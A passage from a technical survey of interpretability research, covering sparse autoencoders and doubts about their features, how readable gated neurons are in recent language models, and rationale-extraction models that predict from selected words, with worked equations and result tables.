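Some researchers try to build models that are easier to read. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes models with few connections between their parts, whose mechanisms are often simple enough to draw on a whiteboard. These models are extremely expensive to train and run, and their developers doubt that the method will ever produce frontier models directly. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) add a layer near the output that ties directions to concepts from a labelled library of more than 33,000. The layer reduced predictive performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. Their model, Steerling-8B, came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16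 times as much computation. This approach labels a new layer rather than making the existing neurons readable, and part of each prediction still bypasses the labelled concepts.

### Sparse autoencoders

The other response is to leave the model alone and separate the overlapping features afterwards. A sparse autoencoder takes the activations *x* of a layer and computes a much longer list of feature activations *f*, from which it rebuilds *x*:

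*f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ(*x* − *b*) + *c*)

*x̂* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *W*ₑ is a learned matrix, *b* and *c* are learned constants, and each *d*ᵢ is the direction of one feature. The standard loss function is the average over many activations of

|*x* − *x̂*|² + λ · (|*f*₁| + |*f*₂| + …)

Faruqui and colleagues used the same reconstruction error and sparsity penalty for word vectors. A larger λ gives sparser descriptions and worse reconstructions. Newer versions often drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest feature activations, a variant called TopK.

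In general, a long list cannot be recovered from a shorter one. In the two-feature example, *h* = 0 could mean that neither feature is active or that both are. If each feature is active 5% of the time, neither is active in 99.7% of those cases. The method relies on the sparser answer, the one with fewer active features, usually being right for real features too.

Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on the neurons of their one-layer model, and studied one with 4,096 features in detail. Its median feature scored 12 on the scale where the median neuron scored 0. They also had a language model explain each feature or neuron and then judge which output tokens that feature or neuron would make more likely. The language model was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

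One feature activated on Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this feature was active, and 98% of those with strong activations. No single neuron corresponded to the feature. Its direction had sizeable weights on 27 neurons, and the neuron that tracked it most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages. It makes sense to store features for different languages together, because a text is rarely in two languages at once. When Bricken and colleagues subtracted the Arabic feature from the activations, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. Since the autoencoder was given no information about the model's output, this is good evidence that the model used the feature.

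The description was incomplete, though. When the researchers replaced the neurons' activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the benefit it normally got from that layer. The largest autoencoder, which had 256 times as many features as there were neurons, raised this to 94.5%.

### Whether the features are real

If a model contains a definite set of features, two autoencoders trained on it should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on one feed-forward network of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared under different seeds. Autoencoders with the standard penalty were more consistent than TopK ones. Paulo and Belrose conclude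 that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations but should not be treated as a complete list of what the model uses.

The features that do recur seem to be the important ones. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another run. Stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of spelling or form. Groups of unstable features nevertheless covered the same low-dimensional regions of the space in every run, though the autoencoders' axes within those regions differed. This resembles the rotation problem for word vectors on a smaller scale.

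Agreement between runs still wouldn't show that the features are correct. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether autoencoders recover the correct features from artificial activations. They built each vector of 100 numbers from about 20 of 3,200 known directions, and gave the autoencoders the right number of features and the right sparsity. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. Three other current designs recovered almost none but still explained about 67% of the variation in the vectors, so an autoencoder can evidently reconstruct activations quite well from the wrong directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real data, TopK recovered 43% and the other three between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

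For real models nobody knows the true features, so Korznikov and colleagues built autoencoders that could hardly have found them. In some, the feature directions were random and training could not change them. In others, training could move each direction only a limited distance from its random start. In a third kind, the weights that determine when each feature activates were random and fixed. They compared these with ordinary autoencoders, mainly on Gemma-2-2B:

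| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Readability, scored automatically | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Single features that match a known concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted changes to the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Each partly random version still learned everything that its restriction left free. The limit on movement let a direction turn about 37 degrees from its start, so up to 0.6 of its length could point towards something learned. Bricken and colleagues had also trained an autoencoder on a copy of their model with shuffled weights, as a control. The autoencoder found many features for single tokens, but Bricken and colleagues couldn't make sense of most of the others. People who read features closely may therefore detect differences that automatic scores miss.

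Even so, scores this close cannot establish that an autoencoder has found the features a model uses. The last row weakens the case most, because intervening on a model is usually a stricter test. Some interventions on particular features do succeed. For example, removing plural features made Pythia-70M choose singular verbs. Such a result is evidence about the features tested, but not a reason to trust the thousands of others that the same autoencoder produced.

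## How readable individual neurons are in recent language models

The features an autoencoder finds may not be the units a model uses, but neurons are certainly part of the model. In 2026, several groups returned to studying neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argued that until researchers know more about what a model's true features look like, it would be prudent to learn as much as possible from neurons first. The models had also changed. The neurons that scored so badly in 2023 came from GPT-2 and a one-layer transformer, which both have an older kind of feed-forward block, while Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 have gated neurons.

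### What a gated neuron reads and writes

A gated (SwiGLU) neuron has three weight vectors, each as long as the hidden state *x*. The block compares the state with two of them, the gate vector *g* and the "up" vector *u*, and multiplies the results to get the activation *a*:

*a* = SiLU(*g* · *x*) × (*u* · *x*)

SiLU(*z*) = *z* / (1 + exp(−*z*))

It then adds *a* × *w* to the residual stream, where *w* is the neuron's output vector. SiLU hardly changes large positive numbers and brings large negative ones close to zero, so the neuron stays almost silent unless the state matches *g*. The comparison with *u* can have either sign:

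| *g* · *x* | *u* · *x* | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.72 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.72 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.28 |
| −3 | −2 | 0.28 |

When the gate is open, the neuron can therefore add or subtract *w*. Researchers call the two signs the neuron's *poles* and often describe them separately, because quite different texts can produce them. Someone who listed together the texts with the strongest positive and negative activations would probably see two themes and call the neuron polysemantic.

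The vector *w* itself never changes. Whatever made the neuron fire, it adds some multiple of the same vector. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore treat a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. (A steering vector is one that researchers add to a hidden state to push the output in a chosen direction.)

Looking at what makes a neuron fire isn't enough to understand what it does. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, neuron 2760 in layer 28 fires on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The prompts have little to do with each other, but Shone and Dunlap found that the neuron adds "John" in both cases. An automatically written description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John.

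People who call neurons readable may mean that the texts that activate a neuron have something in common, that the neuron adds one thing to the stream when it fires, or that a person can follow a whole computation through the neurons involved. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, the John neuron activates on unrelated texts but has a simple output, and knowing both facts doesn't explain how the model produced the name of the Gospel's author.

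### How many jobs a neuron has

Nobody in the dispute denies that many neurons fire on varied texts. The disagreement is about how varied they are and why.

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles do one main job, though many also have minor offshoots. Another 7% or so do two related jobs. Cammarata cannot yet explain the remaining 2% to 4%, which is more than 60,000 of the model's roughly 3.3 million poles. Cammarata reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3.

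The percentages depend on how strong an activation must be to count. One neuron's strong activations are about the Titanic, while its weak ones include other voyages, steam engines and other technologies of the period, so it has one function at a high threshold and several related ones at a low threshold. The percentages also depend on the software used. Some of the Titanic neuron's activations seemed unrelated because the software looked only at the preceding text and missed that "boat" was about to come next. Cammarata discusses these problems and regards the 90% as a rough guide. An earlier draft left the number out, but its reviewers were confused without one.

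Cammarata is more interested in why things share a neuron. If superposition is the reason, the grouping is close to arbitrary and a researcher learns almost nothing from it. Cammarata instead proposes *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things during training, and then things related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The first and last look unrelated, but someone who knows that "diy" links them can understand the neuron.

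Much of the evidence for this comes from InceptionV1, the early image-recognition network where researchers first described polysemantic neurons. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements that other researchers had designed to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small versions had neurons for broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. They should instead have been full of arbitrary mixtures if a network mixes unrelated things when it runs out of neurons.

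That is a real difficulty for superposition as an account of this network, though it doesn't settle the matter for language models. Cammarata now thinks the neuron for cat faces and car fronts detects a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest that summarised an MIT Technology Review article about the essay. This reading is less convincing on its own, because one can find some resemblance between almost any two things after the fact. It needs a prediction to back it up, for example that V shapes on other objects activate the neuron too.

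Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. A companion paper by Cammarata and four other Goodfire researchers, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), reports more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that divides its feed-forward layers into experts. To identify a neuron's functions, they traced which earlier neurons drove its activation and which later neurons used its output, rather than relying only on whether the activating texts seemed similar. They then grouped the cases with similar connections into *modes*. Most neurons had a single mode, or one whose effects far outweighed the others'.

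Grouping by connections makes the count less subjective, but someone still has to decide how different two sets of connections must be to count as separate. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic, such as a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for tornadoes. "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "ado", so people might disagree about whether the neuron responds to two subjects or to one spelling pattern.

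Other work from the same year still starts from the older view. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a system in which several language-model agents split a neuron's behaviour into separate components, describe each one, and revise the descriptions after checking them against the neuron's activations. In three open models, these descriptions matched the activations better than descriptions written in a single pass, so a single short label evidently leaves something out. The better match does not show whether the missing part is unrelated to the label or is one of Cammarata's offshoots.

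### Predicting a neuron from its description

The 2023 work on automatic explanations found that a neuron's label can sound right but be wrong. Tigges and colleagues therefore had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them, and tested whether the descriptions were useful.

In the simplest test, a language model received a description of a neuron and had to distinguish passages on which the neuron fires from random text. It was right 95% of the time, but the task is fairly easy. If a neuron fires on mentions of Colorado, even a vague description such as "places in the American West" would often be enough, because random passages rarely mention Colorado. Distinguishing passages about Colorado from passages about Utah would be harder.

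Simulating a neuron from its description is more demanding. Switching a neuron off makes the model's predictions worse. Tigges and colleagues had a language model guess the neuron's activation token by token from the description, then replaced the real values with those guesses. This undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could possibly undo. The figure applies to strong activations. Weak ones are harder to describe but matter less, because neurons had most of their effect through the highest 3% and the lowest 3% of their activations.

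The agents could also use the descriptions to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is probably the best evidence of the three, because a description that merely fitted a few sample passages would be little help in writing such text. However, it only concerns what activates a neuron most, and all of these tests could miss a rare second pattern that also activates the neuron.

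### What a neuron adds when it fires

Shone and Dunlap, who did their work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, looked at what a neuron contributes to the output. They used the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, which turns a vector from the middle of the network into a list of tokens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. Averaging such tables over many token positions gives one matrix per layer, and multiplying a neuron's output vector by that matrix gives the tokens that the vector tends to promote later on.

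They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off and by moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. An output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, contrary to an old worry that each layer might have its own code.

The 1% figure describes what a neuron adds on a single occasion. A neuron that adds one concept with its positive pole and an unrelated one with its negative pole would not count as an exception, because it never adds both at once. The lens is also imperfect. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some token positions contribute very noisy values that corrupt the average, and they built a version that mostly discards them. Noise in the lens could hide a weak second concept or make one appear that isn't there.

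*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) instead describes a way to take the weights apart, by learning several rotations of one of a neuron's weight vectors. Each vector in the model's space gives a score to every token in the vocabulary, and the method optimizes the rotations so that these scores have high kurtosis, meaning that a few tokens score far above the rest. A penalty keeps each rotated vector close to the original. The paper calls the resulting vectors *vocabulary channels* and tests them on the versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B trained to follow instructions.

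The method would have little purpose if every neuron's weights already corresponded to one clear group of tokens. But "John", "Johannes" and "Gospel" could be separate channels and still belong to one concept, so the result doesn't contradict Shone and Dunlap's.

All of this also assumes that adding a given vector always has the same kind of effect. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector that steered a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was applied. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each worked for one task but steered towards an unrelated task when added together. A neuron applies its vector at many strengths, always together with the vectors of other neurons, so its effect could vary in the same way. The experiment proves that such vectors exist, but because Hewitt searched for them, it doesn't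 show how often a model's own neurons behave like that.

One way around these questions is to test whether the readings are useful. In their second study, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by their top passages, descriptions and J-lens readings, without further training. The chosen neurons mostly beat keyword and similarity searches at finding harmful text, but they tended to lose to classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their outputs worked about as well as trained steering vectors. The chosen neurons would not have worked if the labels had been mostly wrong.

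### How many neurons matter at once

Reading neurons one at a time helps only if a manageable number of them produce the behaviour being studied. Arora and colleagues tested whether this is the case using *circuits*, small parts of a network that can produce a given behaviour without the rest. They studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, after "The secretaries near the cars", the model should give "have" a higher score than "has".

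They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the difference between the two scores, using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence patterns. Then they kept only the top neurons, fixed all others at their average activation, and measured the difference again on 40 new pairs per pattern. The result is the share of the behaviour that the circuit preserves:

share = (*D*(circuit) − *D*(none)) / (*D*(full model) − *D*(none))

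where *D* is the average difference in scores and "none" means that every neuron is fixed at its average. About 200 neurons brought this share close to 1, in a model with some 459,000 neurons at every token position. Fixing the 200 and leaving the rest alone destroyed nearly all of the behaviour, so there was no second mechanism to take over.

Arora and colleagues identify two reasons why earlier comparisons favoured sparse autoencoders. First, previous studies had often treated the coordinates of the feed-forward block's *output* as neurons. Those coordinates belong to the residual stream, which has no strongly preferred axes, and circuits built from them needed about 100 times as many units as circuits built from true neurons. Second, the studies had estimated contributions with integrated gradients, which averages the model's sensitivity over a series of in-between inputs and is noisy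 in deep networks. Arora and colleagues replaced it with RelP, which temporarily treats the attention weights, the normalisation and the gate's switching as constants. Autoencoder features gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons with integrated gradients, but the difference disappeared with RelP.

This removes one argument for autoencoders, which is that a computation involves too many neurons. It doesn't show that the 200 neurons are readable, and choosing between "has" and "have" is a very small part of what a model does.

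Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations at each step, and the model's loss on ordinary text rose by 2.9%. If the loss started at 2, that rise would mean the model gave the correct next token about 6% less probability. They call the effect on the model's capabilities modest.

The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) pointed out in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that this figure leaves out the model's shared expert, which processes every token. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts but left the shared expert untouched. Counting the shared expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. If all the active neurons are ranked together, 12% must be kept to stay within the same rise in loss.

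The same post extends the test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, to find out how many neurons each model needs per token if its loss may rise by 2.9%. In every family of models without experts, larger models needed a smaller *share* of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the *number* it needed went up:

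| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These numbers are hundreds of times larger than the 200 neurons in the agreement circuit, but the two tests measure different things. Arora and colleagues counted the neurons needed to preserve one choice between two verbs while the other neurons were held at their averages, which keeps everything the test sentences have in common. The larger numbers count the neurons a model needs to predict whatever comes next when all other neurons are set to zero. Checking one suspected behaviour is a much smaller job than finding out everything the model is doing at a token.

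inneratom-ai also questions whether expert neurons are as selective as they look. A component called the router decides which expert receives each token, so a neuron in an expert may see only a narrow range of tokens in the first place. In two models, sorting the tokens with a standard clustering procedure made neurons look almost as selective as sorting them with the router did. Much of the apparent order in those models therefore comes from the sorting. The model that Tigges and colleagues used has not had this check, and its router pays less attention to which token it is handling, so the result may not carry over. A further study, in which inneratom-ai will label neurons to test Cammarata's 90%, is still to come.

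### From neurons to a whole computation

Arora and colleagues also tried to follow a short chain of reasoning. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Their method found 257 neurons with a sizeable contribution to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's answer. They picked 23 of these with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including groups for Texas, for saying a capital and for saying "Austin".

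They then scaled the activations of each group up or down. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of a different state, as expected if those neurons represented the intermediate step. Adjusting five of the six groups changed the model's answer in ways that fit their supposed roles; the exception was the group for the general idea of a state. For most of the 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron was enough to make the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

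This is good evidence that the model identifies Texas as an intermediate step before answering Austin. But it covers only 23 of the 257 neurons, and the researchers chose those 23 because they were easy to read. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The connections between neurons are an even bigger problem, because the researchers needed about 100,000 of them to preserve a little over 80% of the behaviour in the agreement task.

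Critics of Cammarata's essay were mostly thinking of this larger goal. *Media Monitor* reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of leading models' inner workings, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Chris Potts of Stanford considered it little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be right, because someone can label most of a machine's parts without knowing how they work together. Cammarata agrees that some readers took the claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

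One reason to think that combinations of neurons matter a good deal is that the 459,000 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B all write into a residual stream with only 4,096 coordinates. Most output vectors must therefore overlap with others, so a later neuron that responds to one of them will also pick up a little of the rest. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the stream for similar reasons, but not in the neurons. The stream needs compression much more, and Linsefors argues that if the neurons were in superposition too, the interference would produce too much noise. Linsefors also cites, as support, a method for splitting up a model's weights that found fewer working components in the feed-forward blocks than there are neurons.

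Linsefors states this as a belief, based partly on work on toy models. If it is correct, researchers would still have to work out what happens between neurons, even if Cammarata is right that single neurons are fairly clean.

Anyone can download the weights of all the language models in these studies. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to the two Goodfire texts, testingthewaters (2026) points out that outsiders have no idea whether the techniques apply to companies' unpublished architectures, but considers it reasonable to expect that at least some of the work will transfer.

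## Models that select words first and predict from those words alone

Studies of neurons try to label the parts of a trained model. Lei and colleagues instead restricted what the network could read. If a network receives only twenty words of a beer review, its rating must be based on those words, whatever its hidden states represent. Finding the right twenty is hard because the training data contain only reviews and star ratings, with no indication of which words matter.

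### The selector and the predictor

The system has two neural networks. The *selector* reads the whole text and gives each word a probability of being kept. The system then draws a *mask*, a list with a 1 for each word it keeps and a 0 for each word it drops. If "amber" has a probability of 0.8, its entry is 1 in about four draws out of five. The *predictor* receives only the kept words and turns them into a rating, which Lei and colleagues rescaled from five stars to a number between 0 and 1.

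The simpler version of the selector runs a recurrent network over the text in both directions to compute the probability of keeping each word, then makes an independent random draw for each word. In a more complex version, each probability also depends on the draws for earlier words, which makes it easier to keep whole phrases and avoid keeping the same word twice.

A good mask lets the predictor get the rating right, and it is short and unbroken. For a text *x* with the true rating *y*, the cost of a mask *z* is

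cost(*z*) = (prediction from the kept words − *y*)² + λ₁ · Σ *z*ₜ + λ₂ · Σ |*z*ₜ − *z*ₜ₋₁|

where *z*ₜ is the mask's entry for word *t*. The λ₁ term charges for every kept word. The λ₂ term charges for every break, meaning a place where a kept word stands next to a dropped one.

In a ten-word text with both weights set to 0.1, keeping words 4, 5 and 6 gives three kept words and two breaks, for a total penalty of 0.5. Keeping words 2, 5 and 8 instead gives six breaks and raises the penalty to 0.9. The scattered words are therefore the better choice only if they lower the squared error by more than 0.4 compared with the phrase.

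In the beer experiments the weights were far smaller, with λ₁ between 0.0002 and 0.0004 and λ₂ twice as large. The penalty for keeping one phrase of 20 words was therefore between 0.005 and 0.01. A network given the full review had about the same squared error, 0.0087, which corresponds to an error of roughly half a star.

### Why training on sampled masks is hard

Since the mask is random, training has to minimise the average cost over all possible masks, weighted by their probabilities:

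average cost = sum over all masks *z* of *p*(*z* | *x*) · cost(*z*)

A ten-word text has 1,024 masks. An average beer review, at 145 words, has about 4 × 10⁴³, so nobody can compute the sum directly.

Training normally calculates the gradient, which is how much a small change in each weight would change the error, but this fails for a decision to keep or drop a word. *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (Wu, 2022), a survey of models with such hidden choices, explains that a small change in a score usually leaves the decision the same, so the gradient is zero, and that the gradient is undefined where the decision flips.

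Lei and colleagues got around both problems with an identity from calculus. The derivative of log *p* is the derivative of *p* divided by *p*, so for the selector's weights θ,

gradient of the average cost = sum over all *z* of cost(*z*) · ∂*p*(*z* | *x*)/∂θ

= average over sampled *z* of cost(*z*) · ∂log *p*(*z* | *x*)/∂θ

The last line is an average over masks drawn from the selector, so a few draws give an estimate that is correct on average. This method is called REINFORCE. The predictor is easier to train because its ordinary gradient exists for any mask and only needs averaging over the same draws.

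Being correct on average isn't the same as being reliable. Suppose a single word has a score *s*, the logistic function turns *s* into a keeping probability of 0.5, and the cost is 0.3 if the system keeps the word and 0.5 if it drops it. Training should raise *s*. The derivative of log *p* is 0.5 for a kept word and −0.5 for a dropped one:

| Draw | Cost | Estimated gradient | Estimate after subtracting 0.4 from the cost |
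|---|---|---|---|
| keep | 0.3 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| drop | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| average | | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Training moves *s* against the gradient, so the true gradient of −0.05 raises *s*. But half of all single draws give 0.15 and lower it instead. Subtracting a constant near the typical loss removes the noise completely in this example, but not in a real review, where one loss is used to judge about 145 decisions. If a mask has a low loss because it includes the decisive phrase, every other word in the mask gets the same credit, and it takes many more draws to tell them apart.

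In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) rebuilt Lei's model with BERT and trained it five times on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of sentences from film reviews, changing only the random seed. The runs' F1 scores (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) ranged from 0.47, about as good as guessing between two labels, to 0.84. The model also tended to keep either the whole text or nothing, so they had to fix the length of the selection when testing it.

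### The beer-review experiment

Lei and colleagues had about 1.6 million reviews from the website BeerAdvocate. For 994 of them, people had marked which sentences dealt with which aspect of the beer. The researchers did not use these marks in training, only to check whether the words the model selected for an aspect such as appearance came from sentences about that aspect.

Reviewers' ratings of different aspects of a beer were correlated, at 63.5% on average, so a model could predict the appearance rating quite well from remarks about smell. For each aspect, Lei and colleagues selected 80,000 to 90,000 reviews in which its rating was hard to predict from the other ratings, and trained a separate model on them. They left out taste because its rating remained too closely correlated with the overall rating.

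They compared the selector with two other methods. One was a linear model that gives every word and every pair of neighbouring words a fixed weight. The other was a network that averages its hidden states using attention weights, with the most heavily weighted words as the rationale. The table gives the share of selected words that lay in the right sentences:

| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
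|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 38.3% | 21.6% | 24.9% |
| Attention | 80.6% | 88.4% | 65.3% |
| Selector, independent draws | 94.8% | 93.8% | 79.3% |
| Selector, linked draws | 96.3% | 95.1% | 80.2% |

For appearance, the selector with linked draws kept 14% of the text, and the other methods kept 13%. For smell and palate, every method kept 7%.

The result is impressive for a system that learned only from star ratings. However, any word in the right sentence counted as correct, even "the", so the test can't distinguish a well-chosen phrase from a poor one in the same sentence. The test also measures plausibility, since it compares the selection with what people marked. The result depended on reviews chosen to break the correlation between the ratings, and someone with ordinary data might not be able to find such reviews.

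A second experiment tested how well models find similar questions on a help forum for the Ubuntu operating system. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how high the similar questions ranked. Using the full body of each question gave a score of 53.0. The linked selector scored 54.6 with 12% of the words and 55.6 with about a third of them. Forum posts contain a lot of irrelevant detail, so dropping most of the text can help a little.

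### Masks that let gradients through

Later designs mostly tried to avoid the noisy gradient. One way is to take the randomness out of the selector by first drawing a random number from a fixed distribution, then computing the mask from that number and the selector's output with a formula that has a usable gradient. The error signal can then pass from the predictor through each mask entry to the selector, so each word gets its own signal instead of a share in one total. Wu notes that such gradients vary less in practice than REINFORCE's, which use the loss only as a single number.

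The *Gumbel-softmax* method adds random noise to a word's log-probability, divides the sum by a "temperature", and applies the logistic function. A sum of 1 gives a mask entry of 0.73 at a temperature of 1, and 0.99995 at a temperature of 0.1. Low temperatures bring the entries close to 0 or 1, but never exactly to either. During training, the predictor therefore receives scaled-down versions of words that it will not receive at all in use.

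Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, designed a distribution, HardKuma, that does produce exact zeros and ones. The selector gives each word two positive numbers, *a* and *b*. The system draws *u* evenly between 0 and 1 and computes

*k* = (1 − (1 − *u*)^(1/*b*))^(1/*a*)

It then stretches *k* from the range 0 to 1 to a slightly wider one, for example −0.1 to 1.1, and cuts off whatever lies outside 0 to 1. With *a* = *b* = 0.5:

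| *u* | *k* | Stretched | Mask entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | −0.06 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 1.08 | 1 |

With these settings, the entry is exactly 0 about 16% of the time and exactly 1 about 21% of the time. Because the probability of an exact zero has a simple formula, the expected number of kept words does too, and the model can be trained to keep a chosen share of the text. The weight on the length penalty goes up while the model keeps more than that share and down while it keeps less.

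On the beer reviews, 98.1% of the words that HardKuma kept for appearance were in the right sentences, compared with 94.8% for the researchers' own version of Lei's model. Both kept 13% of the text. The gap was wider for palate, at 89.8% to 80.5%. On SST with five grades of sentiment, HardKuma reached 45.8% accuracy with about 40% of the text, compared with 47.4% for a network given the full text and 42.2% for the older method. Most of the words HardKuma dropped were neutral.

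### Controlling the length

A plain length penalty is lowest when the model keeps nothing, so the weight has to be just right. Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, replaced it with a penalty that is lowest at a chosen share π. They started from the idea of an information bottleneck, a summary that carries as little as possible about the input and as much as possible about the answer. Their model keeps or drops whole sentences. If the selector gives a sentence the probability θ, the penalty for that sentence is

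θ · ln(θ/π) + (1 − θ) · ln((1 − θ)/(1 − π))

For π = 0.1, this penalty is 0 at θ = 0.1, 0.07 at θ = 0.01 and 1.76 at θ = 0.9. Dropping a sentence therefore adds little penalty, but keeping one with confidence is worthwhile only if it improves predictions enough to offset the larger penalty. In use, the system keeps the fraction π of sentences with the highest probabilities.

When both parts used BERT, the new penalty gave better predictions than the plain one on all six data sets, though usually worse predictions than a model given the full text. On a fact-checking task it scored 84.7, compared with 83.1 for the plain penalty and 89.5 for the full-text model. On film reviews it scored 84.0, compared with 78.6 for the plain penalty and 91.0 for the full-text model.

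Paranjape and colleagues also trained and tested a model on only the sentences that people had marked as evidence. It scored 97.0 on the film reviews, better than the model with the full text. Evidently, reading less doesn't have to hurt performance if the selection is good enough. But people generally mark evidence for an answer they already know, so their choice of sentences may give the answer away, whereas a selector isn't given the answer. When the researchers supplied human marks for a quarter of the training examples, their model came within a point of the full-text score on fact-checking but stayed more than five points short on the film reviews.

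Guerreiro and Martins (2021), in *SPECTRA*, did away with random masks altogether. Their selector gives every word a score *s*ₜ, and the system looks for the mask that maximises

Σ *s*ₜ*z*ₜ + *r* · Σ *z*ₜ*z*ₜ₊₁ − ½ Σ *z*ₜ²

while keeping no more than a set number of words. The bonus *r* rewards neighbours that stay together. Suppose four words have scores of 0.60, 0.50, 0 and 0.55, the bonus is 0.1, and the limit is two words. The first and last words have the highest scores and add up to 1.15, but the first two add up to 1.10 plus the bonus, or 1.20, so the system keeps the phrase. The squared term lets entries take values between 0 and 1 and change gradually with the scores, which gives exact gradients, while many entries still end up at exactly 0.

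Guerreiro and Martins compared SPECTRA with Lei's model, a Gumbel-softmax version of that model, and HardKuma. They trained each with recurrent networks and five random seeds. The table gives average F1 scores for models that read the full text and for models limited to about 15% or 20% of it. For sampled masks and Gumbel-softmax, it shows the version that keeps the highest-scoring words.

| | SST | AG News (topics) | IMDB (film reviews) | Hotels (location) |
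|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sampled masks, as in Lei's model | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Gumbel-softmax | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| HardKuma | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| SPECTRA | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

(HardKuma's published averages for AG News and IMDB lie outside the ranges printed beside them, so the two are probably swapped.)

SPECTRA came close to the full-text model or beat it, and its results varied little between random seeds. The hotel result is weaker evidence because that test set has only 200 reviews. Gumbel-softmax did worse than plain sampling on three of the four data sets, so a smoother gradient did not help by itself. One likely reason is that Gumbel-softmax gives words partial weights during training, but the model keeps or drops each word entirely when it is used.

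Tuning also has a large effect on such comparisons. Jain and colleagues had measured only about 0.60 for HardKuma on SST, but they had not searched for good settings and had imposed a fixed length in testing. Guerreiro and Martins tuned it carefully, tested it as its designers intended, and got 0.80 with a simpler network. Even then, some runs on the beer reviews kept no words.

### Training the parts separately

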